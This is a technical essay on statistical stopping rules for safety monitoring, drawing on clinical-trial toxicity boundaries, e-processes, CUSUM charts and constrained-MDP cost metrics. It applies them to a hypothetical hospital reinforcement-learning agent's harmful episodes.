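Each of these rules has a number, $c$, $c_B$ or the threshold for $r_n$, that statisticians must adjust to get the intended alpha. With a count of yes-or-no outcomes, they can calculate the false-alarm probability exactly. Let $q_n(x)$ be the probability that the trial is still running after $n$ patients and has seen $x$ toxicities. Then

$$q_n(x) = (1-p)\,q_{n-1}(x) + p\,q_{n-1}(x-1)$$

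for every $x$ below the boundary. Any probability that lands on or above the boundary belongs to trials that stop at patient $n$. Adding up those amounts with $p = p_0$ gives alpha. This is the same procedure as the one for large trials, with sums in place of integrals.

RDocumentation's page on *stoppingrule*, software for designing these rules, gives an example with 30 patients, a tolerated toxicity rate of 20% and an alpha of 10%. The prior is Beta(0.6, 2.4), which has as much weight as data from three patients. The rule stops the trial after three toxicities among the first three or four patients, four among the first five or six, five among the first seven to ten, and so on up to 11 among 30.

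At the tolerated rate, the probability that the first three patients all have toxicities is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. The probability that exactly two of the first three do and the fourth also does is 1.9%. The rule has therefore used 2.7 percentage points of its 10% alpha after four patients, and 9.96 points after thirty.

The threshold $c_B$ that produces this boundary is 0.963. A 10% alpha does not correspond to a 90% posterior probability that the rate is too high, because that probability describes the toxicity rate given the data so far, while alpha is the probability of stopping wrongly at any of the 30 checks.

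Different thresholds can produce the same stopping rule, because a count can only take whole numbers. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026) plans a safety check after 12 patients, with a uniform prior and a maximum acceptable toxicity rate of 30%. The check stops the trial if the posterior probability of a higher rate is at least 0.655. Four toxicities give a probability of 0.654 and five give 0.835, so any threshold between those values would stop the trial at five. *E2D* chooses the threshold to maximize the probability of stopping at a true rate of 40%, while keeping that probability to at most 10% at a true rate of 20%. By direct calculation, stopping at five gives a 56% probability of stopping at a true rate of 40% and a 7% probability at 20%.

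Exact calculation becomes impractical when the result also depends on when patients enrol and when their toxicities occur, so designers use simulation instead. Simulating higher toxicity rates also gives the rule's other operating characteristics, such as its power and the expected number of toxicities.

In the example with 30 patients, a true toxicity rate of 25% gives a 24% chance of stopping and an expected 6.5 toxicities. At a rate of 30%, the chance of stopping is 44% and the expected number of toxicities is 6.9. At 40%, they are 81% and 6.4. A moderately toxic treatment can injure more people in a trial than a very toxic one because the trial takes longer to stop. A developer who tests a halting rule only against dramatic failures will miss this effect.

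### Patients still under observation

A toxicity may take weeks to appear. Suppose researchers want to know whether each patient has one within 100 days. If they include patients only after their 100 days are over, their information is always out of date. But if they count everyone who is well so far as having no toxicity, they will underestimate the rate.

One solution is to pause enrolment. The pancreatic cancer trial in *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* monitors complications for 90 days after surgery and suspends enrolment after the sixth patient so that the safety checks can catch up. Its Bayesian rule also stops enrolment if two of the first three patients have complications. The investigators expected a complication rate of 25%. At that rate, the probability that two or more of the first three patients have complications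 is 16%, so the rule would often interrupt a treatment performing as expected. The investigators may reasonably have judged a temporary suspension worthwhile.

The TITE-Safety method of Martens and colleagues allows enrolment to continue. ("TITE" stands for "time-to-event".) It counts a patient who is partway through the observation period as a fraction of a patient. Someone who has gone 50 days out of 100 without a toxicity counts as half. A patient who has had a toxicity counts as one straight away. So does a patient who has had a competing event, meaning something that rules out the toxicity, such as death from another cause. If $D_1$ patients have had the toxicity, $D_2$ have had a competing event, and each remaining patient $j$ has completed a fraction $w_j$ of the observation period, the effective sample size is

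$$\tilde n = D_1 + D_2 + \sum_j w_j.$$

Suppose ten patients have enrolled in a trial with a 100-day period. Two have had toxicities and one has died from another cause. Four have completed 100 days without a toxicity, and the other three have so far gone 20, 50 and 80 days without one, respectively. The effective sample size is $2 + 1 + 4 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 8.5$. The researchers then compare the two toxicities with the boundary for 8.5 patients.

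If toxicities are spread evenly over the period, a patient who is halfway through has already faced half the risk, so the probability of having had no toxicity by then is $1 - 0.5p$. The method replaces this with $(1-p)^{0.5}$, which is nearly the same when $p$ is small. At a rate of 15%, the two are 0.925 and 0.922. The likelihood then has the same formula as for an ordinary count, except that the number of patients need not be whole, so all the boundaries above can use $\tilde n$ in place of $n$.

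Martens and colleagues tested the method on simulated cohorts of 50 and 200 patients who enrolled evenly over two years, with 10,000 datasets for each scenario. They could not calculate the new method's false-alarm probability exactly, so they set the critical values as if every patient had complete follow-up. The false-alarm probability still stayed at or below the intended 5% in the main simulations.

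They also compared each rule with a version that waits until a patient's observation period ends before counting that patient. In cohorts of 50 with a tolerated rate of 10% and a true rate of at least 25%, counting partial follow-up led to 15 to 22% fewer toxicities when the period was 100 days and 5 to 8% fewer when it was 30 days, except under the Pocock rule, which did not benefit. Power was about the same. The gain depends on how many patients are under observation at once, which is about seven for a 100-day period and two for a 30-day period when 50 patients enroll over two years. Some of the gain presumably comes from counting toxicities as soon as they happen. A trial could do that without the fractional weights, but it would overstate the rate if it counted patients without toxicities only after their observation periods ended.

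The assumption of evenly spread toxicities need not hold exactly. When toxicities tended to come early, the false-alarm rate rose to between 5 and 7%, because a patient who reaches the halfway point without a toxicity has passed most of the danger but counts as only half a patient. When toxicities tended to come late, the rate fell to between 2 and 5%. Methods that assumed a constant risk over time did worse, with some false-alarm rates above 10% when toxicities came early.

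Martens and colleagues point out that the benefits depend on prompt reporting and checking, which require enough staff and a good data system in a hospital. An RL developer can automate both if harm shows up in the logs. Where a person has to decide whether an episode was harmful, the developer faces a similar delay, and unreviewed episodes resemble patients who are still under observation. But time since the episode reliably indicates how much of the risk has passed only if the review uncovers harm gradually. If an episode is just waiting in a queue, a longer wait is no evidence of whether it was harmful.

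### Redesigning a bone marrow trial

Martens and colleagues applied the method to BMT CTN 0601, a trial of bone marrow transplants for children with severe sickle cell disease. The trial was to enrol 30 patients over four years and had separate stopping rules for death, transplant rejection and severe graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The tolerated rate of severe graft-versus-host disease was 15% within 100 days.

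The Bayesian version of the new rule has an alpha of 5% and a prior worth 7.5 patients, centred on 15%. It stops the trial when the number of cases reaches these values:

| Effective number of patients | Cases needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 4.00 to 6.99 | 4 |
| 7.00 to 11.27 | 5 |
| 11.28 to 15.73 | 6 |
| 15.74 to 20.34 | 7 |
| 20.35 to 25.08 | 8 |
| 25.09 to 29.92 | 9 |
| 29.93 to 30.00 | 10 |

They used simulations to compare it with an O'Brien-Fleming rule and with a truncated SPRT that had a high $p_1$. The last column of the next table is 30 times the true rate.

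| True rate | Chance of stopping: O'Brien-Fleming | Bayesian | SPRT | Expected cases: O'Brien-Fleming | Bayesian | SPRT | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 17% | 17% | 16% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 39% | 39% | 33% | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 62% | 60% | 54% | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 35% | 82% | 79% | 75% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 10.5 |

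Martens and colleagues lean towards the Bayesian rule. At a true rate of 35%, it has slightly less power than the O'Brien-Fleming rule but leads to 0.6 fewer cases and ends the trial 75 days sooner on average. The SPRT leads to the fewest cases, but they think investigators would probably want more power than it has.

None of the rules is good at detecting a rate of 25%, which is two-thirds higher than the tolerated rate. The Bayesian rule stops such a trial only 39% of the time and prevents about one case in six. This is because the trial is too small, not because the data are checked repeatedly. A single test after all 30 patients would have to require at least nine cases to keep its false-alarm probability under 5%, and its power would be only 33%. A single test with 80% power would need roughly 90 patients.

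The same limit applies to RL, despite the much larger number of episodes, because it depends on the number of harmful events expected at the tolerated rate. That number is 4.5 in this trial, and the hospital agent would reach it after 450 episodes. If the agent's true rate were two-thirds above the tolerated rate, a single test at that point would detect the excess only about a third of the time. Unlike the trial's investigators, the agent's developers can usually collect more data, but doing so exposes more people to the harm.

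In the actual trial, 29 children received a transplant and could be assessed. By day 100 none had died, five had developed severe graft-versus-host disease and three had rejected the transplant. Neither the original rules nor the redesigned ones would have stopped the trial. But the final report, Shenoy, Eapen and colleagues' *A trial of unrelated donor marrow transplantation for children* (2016), records seven deaths related to graft-versus-host disease, all of which came after the 100 days that the stopping rules covered. The trial met its target for survival without major complications at one year, yet the investigators concluded that the treatment was not safe enough for widespread use without better prevention of the disease. A statistically sound stopping rule can therefore miss the most important harm if that harm occurs after the monitoring period or falls outside the rule's definition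 of a toxic event.

A large excess is much easier to detect. In another part of the same study, children received transplants of umbilical cord blood. *Unrelated Donor Cord Blood Transplantation for Children with Severe Sickle Cell Disease* reports that the transplant failed to take in five of the first eight children, and that the investigators suspended enrolment in that group because of the high rejection rate. They had expected a rate of up to 20%. At that rate, the probability of five or more failures among eight children would be about 1%.

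Using several rules at once raises the chance of a false alarm. The original trial had three, each with an alpha of 8%. If the three kinds of harm were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 22%; with an alpha of 5% each, it would be 14%. Martens and colleagues knew of no published method for monitoring several safety outcomes jointly. An RL developer who tracks a dozen kinds of harm could divide alpha among them, but would then have less power to detect each one.

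### The disagreement over Pocock boundaries

In 2024, Martens and Logan recommended either the Pocock rule or the beta-binomial rule with a weak prior. Both stop a trial readily at the start and less readily later. They found that such rules generally had less power than the O'Brien-Fleming rule but led to fewer toxicities. They gave priority to reducing toxicities because a safety rule is meant to limit how many patients an unsafe treatment harms.

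The 2025 simulations gave a different result. The Pocock rule had the lowest power of the six rules tested, and the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming rules led to the most toxicities. The truncated SPRT with a high $p_1$ led to the fewest, followed by the Bayesian rule with a strong prior and the SPRT with a lower $p_1$. The weak-prior Bayesian rule that the earlier paper had recommended generally had lower power and led to more toxicities than the strong-prior version.

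Martens and colleagues attribute Pocock's poor results to how early it spends its alpha. It had spent at least 2.5 percentage points of the 5% by the time the first tenth of the patients had been monitored. A calculation for 50 patients, a tolerated rate of 10% and a check after every patient shows why this matters. Pocock's boundary stops the trial if two of the first three patients have toxicities. At the tolerated rate, the probability of that is 2.8%, more than half of the total alpha. If the true rate is 25%, this early check stops only 16% of trials, and the rest continue under a boundary made lenient to offset the alpha already spent. By the fiftieth patient, stopping the trial requires 12 toxicities under Pocock and 10 under O'Brien-Fleming.

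Stopping early prevents many toxicities in the few trials it affects, but the lenient boundary allows more in all the rest. Moving from O'Brien-Fleming towards a rule that stops more readily at the start seems to reduce toxicities up to a point and increase them after that, which would explain why the rules in between did best. The 2025 paper does not give this explanation. Its discussion repeats the older generalization that rules that stop more readily at the start have fewer toxicities, which its own results for Pocock contradict.

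The studies also differ in ways that could affect the ranking. The 2024 rules counted only patients with complete follow-up, whereas the 2025 rules counted partial follow-up, which helped every rule except Pocock. The main 2025 results also included competing events, although Martens and colleagues got similar results without them. The method of counting toxicities could also matter. According to the software manual by Martens, Lian and Logan, *Create and Evaluate Stopping Rules for Safety Monitoring*, the expected number of toxicities for a rule based on complete follow-up leaves out patients still under observation at the time of stopping unless the user supplies the lengths of the observation and enrolment periods. Leaving them out makes any early stop look more protective than it is. The same problem arises in RL when an agent runs many episodes in parallel, because it may already be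 doing harm in some of them when the stopping rule triggers.

For RL, the 2025 result is a reason not to combine a Pocock boundary with a check after every episode. Suppose the hospital team did this from the first episode, with a constant boundary of 4 for $Z$. One harmful episode among the first five would halt the agent. At the tolerated rate of one in 100, this has a 4.9% chance of happening, which uses up almost the entire alpha before the sixth episode of 100,000. The boundary would therefore have to be higher than 4, but even at 4 the team would need 1,126 harmful episodes to stop the agent at the end of the run. With five scheduled looks, the Pocock-type boundary needed only 1,066. Pocock's approach is much more reasonable when the first look comes after thousands of episodes, as it did in that schedule.

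Martens and Logan advise designers to compare the operating characteristics of candidate rules at several possible toxicity rates before choosing one. For the hospital agent, designers might decide from this comparison to use two rules together. An SPRT designed to detect a rate of two harmful episodes in 100 would detect a seriously harmful agent within about a thousand episodes. An O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary at the five scheduled looks would detect an agent with a rate of 1.2 in 100, which the SPRT would miss. Giving each rule an alpha of 2.5% would keep the combined chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

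## Tests that stay valid at every look

Most of the stopping rules described so far need a planned total of patients, episodes or statistical information. An RL developer may not have one, because training may continue for as long as the system keeps improving, and a deployed system may run for years. Automated logs also make it easy to test after every episode.

Tests based on e-processes need no planned total and never run out of alpha. They use the same threshold at every look, and their cap on false alarms holds for any number of looks, including one an engineer adds because the results seem worrying. The idea goes back to the mathematician Jean Ville's work in 1939, but Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, date the surge of interest to about 2017.

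Some AI researchers already use these tests for other purposes. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses two of them to decide when a language model should stop working on a question. One measures the evidence for answering, and the other measures the evidence for giving up. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) built a similar alarm that can interrupt an AI agent partway through a task.

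### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

A bettor doubts that the hypothetical hospital agent keeps to its limit of one harmful episode in 100. She starts with $1 and cannot borrow. Before each episode, she may bet part of her money that it will be harmful. A winning bet returns 100 times the stake and a losing bet returns nothing, which are fair odds if the harm rate is exactly one in 100. If the rate is at or below that limit, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence that the rate is higher.

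Let $M_n$ be her money after $n$ episodes. At exactly the tolerated rate, her expected money after the next episode equals what she has now. A process with this property is a martingale, and a test martingale is one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. At a lower harm rate she loses money on average, which makes $M_n$ a test supermartingale:

$$E[M_n \mid \text{past}] \le M_{n-1}.$$

Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever becoming rich in such a game:

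$$P(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose alpha is 5% and the bettor quits when she has $20 or after $N$ episodes, whichever comes first. Quitting early cannot make an unfavourable game profitable, so her expected money when she quits is at most $1. If $q$ is the probability that she reaches $20 within $N$ episodes, her expected money is also at least $20q$. So $q$ is at most 5%. This holds for every $N$, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is also at most 5%.

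An e-process is a more general version of the bettor's money. It is any process that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time, meaning any rule for quitting that uses only what has happened so far. Its value at a given moment is an e-value. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some null hypotheses are too broad for a single betting game. For these, Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as the smallest of a bettor's fortunes across many games played at once. Ville's inequality still applies, so a rule that halts a run when the e-process reaches $1/\alpha$ has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$.

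### A test for harmful episodes

Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026), in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, apply the betting idea to one-group trials with yes-or-no outcomes. A bettor who suspects that the true rate is $p_1$ makes her money grow fastest in the long run by always staking the fraction $(p_1-p_0)/(1-p_0)$ of it. If she suspects that the hospital agent's harm rate is 3%, she stakes 2.02%. A harmful episode then triples her money, and a harmless one costs her the stake. With $X_n$ harmful episodes among the first $n$, she has

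$$M_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{X_n}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-X_n}.$$

This is the likelihood ratio from Wald's SPRT. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that stopping when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ is the same as running the SPRT without a boundary for accepting the null hypothesis.

The guarantee does not require episodes to be independent of one another. Let $\pi_n$ be the probability that episode $n$ is harmful, given everything that happened before it. On average, the episode multiplies the evidence by

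$$\pi_n\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-\pi_n)\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = 1 + \frac{(\pi_n-p_0)(p_1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

This is at most 1 whenever $\pi_n$ is at most $p_0$. The test therefore stays valid even if training changes the policy after every episode and the agent reacts to its earlier failures, as long as the chance of harm never rises above 1%. A long-run average below 1% is not enough. If each failure were usually followed immediately by two more, a single cluster could multiply the evidence by 27 and halt an agent whose overall failure rate was acceptable.

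Suppose the developers choose an alternative of 3% and an alpha of 5%. The evidence starts at 1, and the rule stops the agent when it reaches 20. Each harmful episode multiplies the evidence by 3, and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.98. The rule therefore stops the agent at the third harmful episode if that comes by episode 17, otherwise at the fourth if that comes by episode 72, or at the fifth if that comes by episode 127. The limit rises by about 55 episodes for each further harmful one.

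At a true rate of 3%, the logarithm of the evidence rises on average by

$$0.03\ln 3 + 0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.0132$$

per episode. It has to rise by $\ln 20$, or about 3.00, which takes roughly 228 episodes. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, recommend the same calculation, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the growth rate, as a counterpart to the usual sample-size formula.

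The calculation is slightly optimistic because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of reaching it exactly. With this overshoot, the average is nearer 260 episodes, about eight of them harmful. Half of all runs at this rate stop by about episode 180. Overshoot also makes false alarms rarer than Ville's inequality allows. At a true rate of 1%, the agent has about a 3.5% chance of ever triggering the rule.

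Like the truncated SPRT, this test can miss a moderate excess. Its evidence rises on average only if more than about 1.82% of episodes are harmful. An agent with a true harm rate of 1.5% has about a 31% chance of ever triggering the rule. If the rule never triggers, the agent will cause about 1,500 harmful episodes in a run of 100,000, which is 500 too many.

### Averaging over several harm rates

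The bettor can protect herself by dividing her dollar among several alternatives before the run begins. Her total is still an e-process, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If she puts 20 cents on each of five alternatives (1.2%, 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 5%), her total is always at least a fifth of what she would have had by putting the whole dollar on the best of them. The averaged test with a threshold of 20 therefore stops no later than a test of the best alternative alone with a threshold of 100.

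The table shows roughly how many episodes each test needs, ignoring overshoot. The figures for the average of five are upper limits because the other alternatives also contribute some evidence.

| True harm rate | Alternative fixed at 3% | Average of five | Alternative equal to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Evidence tends to fall | 24,300 | 15,800 |
| 1.5% | Evidence tends to fall | 4,200 | 2,700 |
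| 2% | 1,520 | 1,180 | 770 |
| 3% | 228 | 350 | 228 |
| 5% | 84 | 112 | 73 |

If the developers guessed correctly that the rate would be 3%, averaging delays the stop by up to about 120 episodes, fewer than four of them harmful. But it also lets the test detect a rate of 1.5%, which the fixed alternative would probably miss. Averaging therefore seems worthwhile unless the developers have strong grounds for expecting a particular rate. Sokolova and Sokolov found that a poor guess can greatly reduce power in a two-group trial as well. The best fixed stake gave 72% power, a stake about a third as large gave 12%, and one more than 50% larger gave 59%.

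With five alternatives, the evidence still tends to fall when the true rate is between 1% and about 1.1%. Spreading the money continuously over all rates above 1% fixes this. If episodes are independent, the evidence then eventually reaches 20 at any constant rate above the limit, although a rate barely above it may take impractically long to detect.

Another method is to update the alternative before each episode, using an estimate from the earlier episodes. The alternative must never fall below the tolerated rate, because the bettor would then be betting that the agent is safe, and the bettor's wealth could grow when the agent was safer than required.

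### Confidence sequences

The developers may also want to know how harmful the agent is. A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible harm rates after every episode. To construct one, they run a separate test martingale $M_n(p)$ for each possible rate $p$ and keep the rates that the evidence has not ruled out:

$$C_n = \{p : M_n(p) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

By Ville's inequality, the martingale for the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval offers a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at a sample size chosen in advance.

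Suppose 20 of the agent's first 1,000 episodes are harmful. The ordinary interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, which excludes the tolerated rate. A confidence sequence that averages evenly over all possible alternatives runs from 0.7% to 4.2%, which includes it. The average of five alternatives, which tests only for excess harm, is 17, just below its threshold of 20. Developers who had planned a single test at episode 1,000 could therefore stop the agent, but those who had been checking after every episode would need a little more evidence.

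RL developers often want to use data from an older policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, is developing confidence sequences for this. In a simple simulated game, ordinary intervals missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the probability that the confidence sequence would ever miss it stayed within the intended limit. The guarantee for these sequences is approximate and requires a large sample, so it is weaker than the exact guarantee for counts of harmful episodes. Developers would have most reason to doubt it at the start of a run, when they have the least data.

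### The cost of checking after every episode

A test that can stop the agent after any episode requires more evidence at each one than a single planned test does. Suppose the hospital team tests once, after 262 episodes, and stops the agent if at least six were harmful. This test has an alpha of 5% and 80% power against a harm rate of 3%. At the same point, the likelihood-ratio test with an alternative of 3% requires eight harmful episodes, and it has stopped only about 64% of agents with that rate. It takes about 385 episodes to stop 80% of them.

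The test stops many agents much sooner, though. If the team caps the run at 385 episodes, the average length is about 210. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports the same pattern for a different statistical problem. Its tests needed a larger maximum sample than fixed-size tests, but their average sample was no larger and sometimes smaller.

A group sequential design can also stop early, so it is a harder standard for the e-process to meet. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with up to 200 patients in each group and success rates of 30% and 45%. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary had 86% power with 20 looks and 87% with five, while the e-process had 72% and 69%. The two methods used similar numbers of patients on average in both cases, so the main disadvantage of the e-process was that it missed more real effects.

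The same simulation's result for checking after every pair of patients deserves little weight. In an apparent reversal, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary's power falls to 10%, against 75% for the e-process. But the boundary's false-alarm probability was 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%, so it was set incorrectly. Under the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, continuous checking should raise the final boundary only from 1.96 to about 2.24, which would reduce power far less.

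For the hospital agent, the better method depends on the size of the excess. At a true rate of 1.2 in 100, the earlier schedule of five looks over 100,000 episodes stops the agent after an average of about 26,000 episodes with the Pocock-type boundary and 41,000 with the O'Brien-Fleming type. The average of five alternatives takes about 24,000 at most, partly because it can stop between looks. At 1.1 in 100, the schedule does better. Its O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary has about a 93% chance of stopping the agent within 100,000 episodes, compared with roughly 50% for the average of five.

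The schedule does better there because it can use all its alpha by a known end, whereas an ordinary e-process reserves some in case the run continues. Baas and colleagues show that a bettor who knows when the game ends can reduce this disadvantage. Suppose she has $12, needs $20, and has one bet left, which she thinks has an 80% chance of doubling her stake. The best stake in the long run is 60% of her money, but winning would then leave her with only $19.20. She should stake at least $8, two-thirds of her money, so that a win gets her to $20.

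They tested this approach in a design for 50 patients, with a response rate of 10% under the null hypothesis and 24.2% under the alternative. The ordinary likelihood ratio had less power than a standard adaptive design. E-processes with stakes tuned to the trial's length did about as well as the standard design, or better.

Tuned stakes have a drawback for open-ended monitoring. A bettor who is behind near the end may stake everything and lose, and evidence that has fallen to zero can never recover. Brannath and Fischer show how to rewrite any adaptive trial design as a test based on e-values, and the reverse, so the two approaches are formally equivalent. They treat the drawback as a general conflict, because a test cannot both use up its alpha by a set date and keep the option of continuing afterwards. That option matters little for a training run with a firm length limit, but monitoring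 a deployed system may depend on it.

Simpler methods also allow many looks. In *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance*, Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) studied comparisons of website versions at Yahoo. They found that with 20 or fewer looks, dividing alpha by the number of looks tends to beat tests designed for continuous checking. For more frequent looks, they suggest stopping only after several significant results. If the rule requires significant results at 5% of the planned looks, each look can use a threshold of $\alpha/20$, however many looks there are.

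That would be a poor rule for the hospital agent. With a check after each of 100,000 episodes, it could not stop the agent before episode 5,000. By then, an agent with a 3% harm rate would have had about 150 harmful episodes. The likelihood-ratio test with the same alpha would stop the agent after about eight harmful episodes.

### CUSUM charts and the time between false alarms

All the tests so far count evidence from the start of the run, so they are slow to detect an agent that starts safe and later deteriorates. Suppose the hospital agent completes 10,000 episodes at the tolerated harm rate of 1%, and the rate then jumps to 3%. With a fixed alternative of 3%, the evidence has shrunk to about $e^{-92}$ by the jump, and it takes about 7,200 more episodes, over 200 of them harmful, to reach 20. The average of five alternatives takes about 1,750 episodes, because its evidence for the smaller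 alternatives has fallen much less.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does not let a safe past count against an alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

$$C_n = L_n \cdot \max(C_{n-1}, 1),$$

where $L_n$ is the likelihood ratio for episode $n$ alone. In the example, $L_n$ is 3 for a harmful episode and about 0.98 for a harmless one. Whenever the evidence falls below 1, the chart raises it back to 1 before the next episode. A long safe period therefore builds up no debt.

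Hospitals use these charts to monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* calls CUSUM a frequent choice for this. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) compared a CUSUM chart that adjusts for each patient's risk with a popular plot of the running difference between expected and actual deaths. In their simulations, the CUSUM chart was better at detecting changes in the rate of adverse events.

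Each time the evidence resets, the chart has another chance to reach its threshold, so even a safe system will trigger a false alarm if it runs long enough. Designers therefore set the average run length, the average time to a false alarm if nothing changes. They judge the chart by its detection delay, the time from a real change to the alarm. Shin and colleagues note that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length if the rates before and after the change are both known. When the later rate is unknown, they average over several alternatives, as before.

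Suppose the hospital team accepts one false alarm per 100,000 episodes on average. If episodes are independent, a threshold of about 635 achieves this. After the rate of harmful episodes jumps from 1% to 3%, the chart raises an alarm within about 445 episodes on average, about 13 of them harmful, however long the agent has been safe. Shin and colleagues also prove that a threshold of $b$ gives an average run length of at least $b$ without assuming independence. To rely on that guarantee, the team would set the threshold at 100,000, which would raise the average delay to about 830 episodes, about 25 of them harmful.

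A bound on the average run length is a much weaker guarantee than a cap on the probability of any false alarm. If the average is 100,000 episodes, a safe agent has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within that many episodes. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, adds that the average doesn't show whether alarms are concentrated near the start. For example, a rule could halt half of all safe agents immediately, let the other half run for 200,000 episodes, and still average 100,000.

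Charts like those Shin and colleagues describe cannot behave this way. Ramdas shows that with a threshold of $b$, their probability of a false alarm in the first $t$ episodes is at most $t/b$. A team that knows the length of its run can therefore use them to detect late deterioration while capping the overall probability of a false alarm. For 100,000 episodes and a cap of 5%, the threshold would be two million, and the chart would take about 1,060 episodes on average to detect a jump to 3%.

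The average run length suits a system that has already passed its safety tests and will operate indefinitely, as long as people can investigate an alarm and restart the system fairly easily. A lifetime cap makes more sense when the main doubt is whether the system was ever safe enough, or when a false alarm would end an expensive project. A developer with both worries could run both tests and use the $t/b$ bound to split alpha between them.

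The average run length also depends on the work the system does. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, simulated more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data and found that a change in the patient mix considerably alters how often a chart gives false alarms. The same problem could arise if a hospital agent began to face a different mix of attacks, so its developers would need to recalculate the threshold when the mix changes.

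## What safe-exploration metrics count as harm

The tests described so far start from a list of episodes, each marked harmful or harmless. Researchers who study safe exploration (how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage) rarely keep such a list. They record a cost at every step and summarize it in one of several ways. The same training run can look safe by one summary and dangerous by another, and some summaries are useless in a stopping rule.

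### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of this research describes a task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost for each action in each state and a limit, $d$, on the expected total. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

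$$\max_{\pi}\; E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later steps less weight, although researchers often report undiscounted totals.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping cost, the measure of harm, separate from reward. A designer who instead subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward has to guess how large it should be, and can't check the guess before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns harmful behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Their paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that record reward and cost separately. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym*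 (2019), describes the goal as algorithms that are safe while learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

An agent can meet the cost limit and still do a lot of harm. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others satisfies a limit of 10. Researchers also often check the limit only on the final policy, and earlier policies may have been much worse.

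The usual training method makes this likely. Lagrangian (or primal-dual) algorithms put a price, $\lambda$, on cost, and the agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The price changes after each update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the current policy's expected cost and $\eta$ controls how fast the price moves. If the price starts at zero, the agent first learns whatever earns the most reward, however costly. The price then climbs until the cost falls below the limit, by which time it is often higher than necessary. The agent becomes overcautious, the price drops, and the cost rises again. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that such algorithms reach the right answer on average over training, while the individual policies keep swinging around it.

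### Six scores for one training run

Suppose the invented hospital agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which a nurse is locked out of patient records. Each episode has 100 steps, and the limit is a cost of 10 per episode. A very short training run has ten episodes, each with a new policy, and the expected costs of these policies are:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
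| Cost | 30 | 18 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Let $C_k$ be the cost in episode $k$ and $K$ the number of episodes. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| Metric | Definition | Value for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Final episode cost | $C_K$ | 3 |
| Cost rate | Total cost divided by total steps | 0.1 |
| Violation regret with cancellation | $\sum_k (C_k - d)$ | 0 |
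| Violation regret without cancellation | $\sum_k [C_k - d]_+$ | 34 |
| Cumulative violation | $\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_k [C_k - d]_+$ | 0.34 |
| Share of unsafe policies | Share of episodes with $C_k > d$ | 40% |

The final episode cost would be 3 even if each of the first nine episodes had cost 100.

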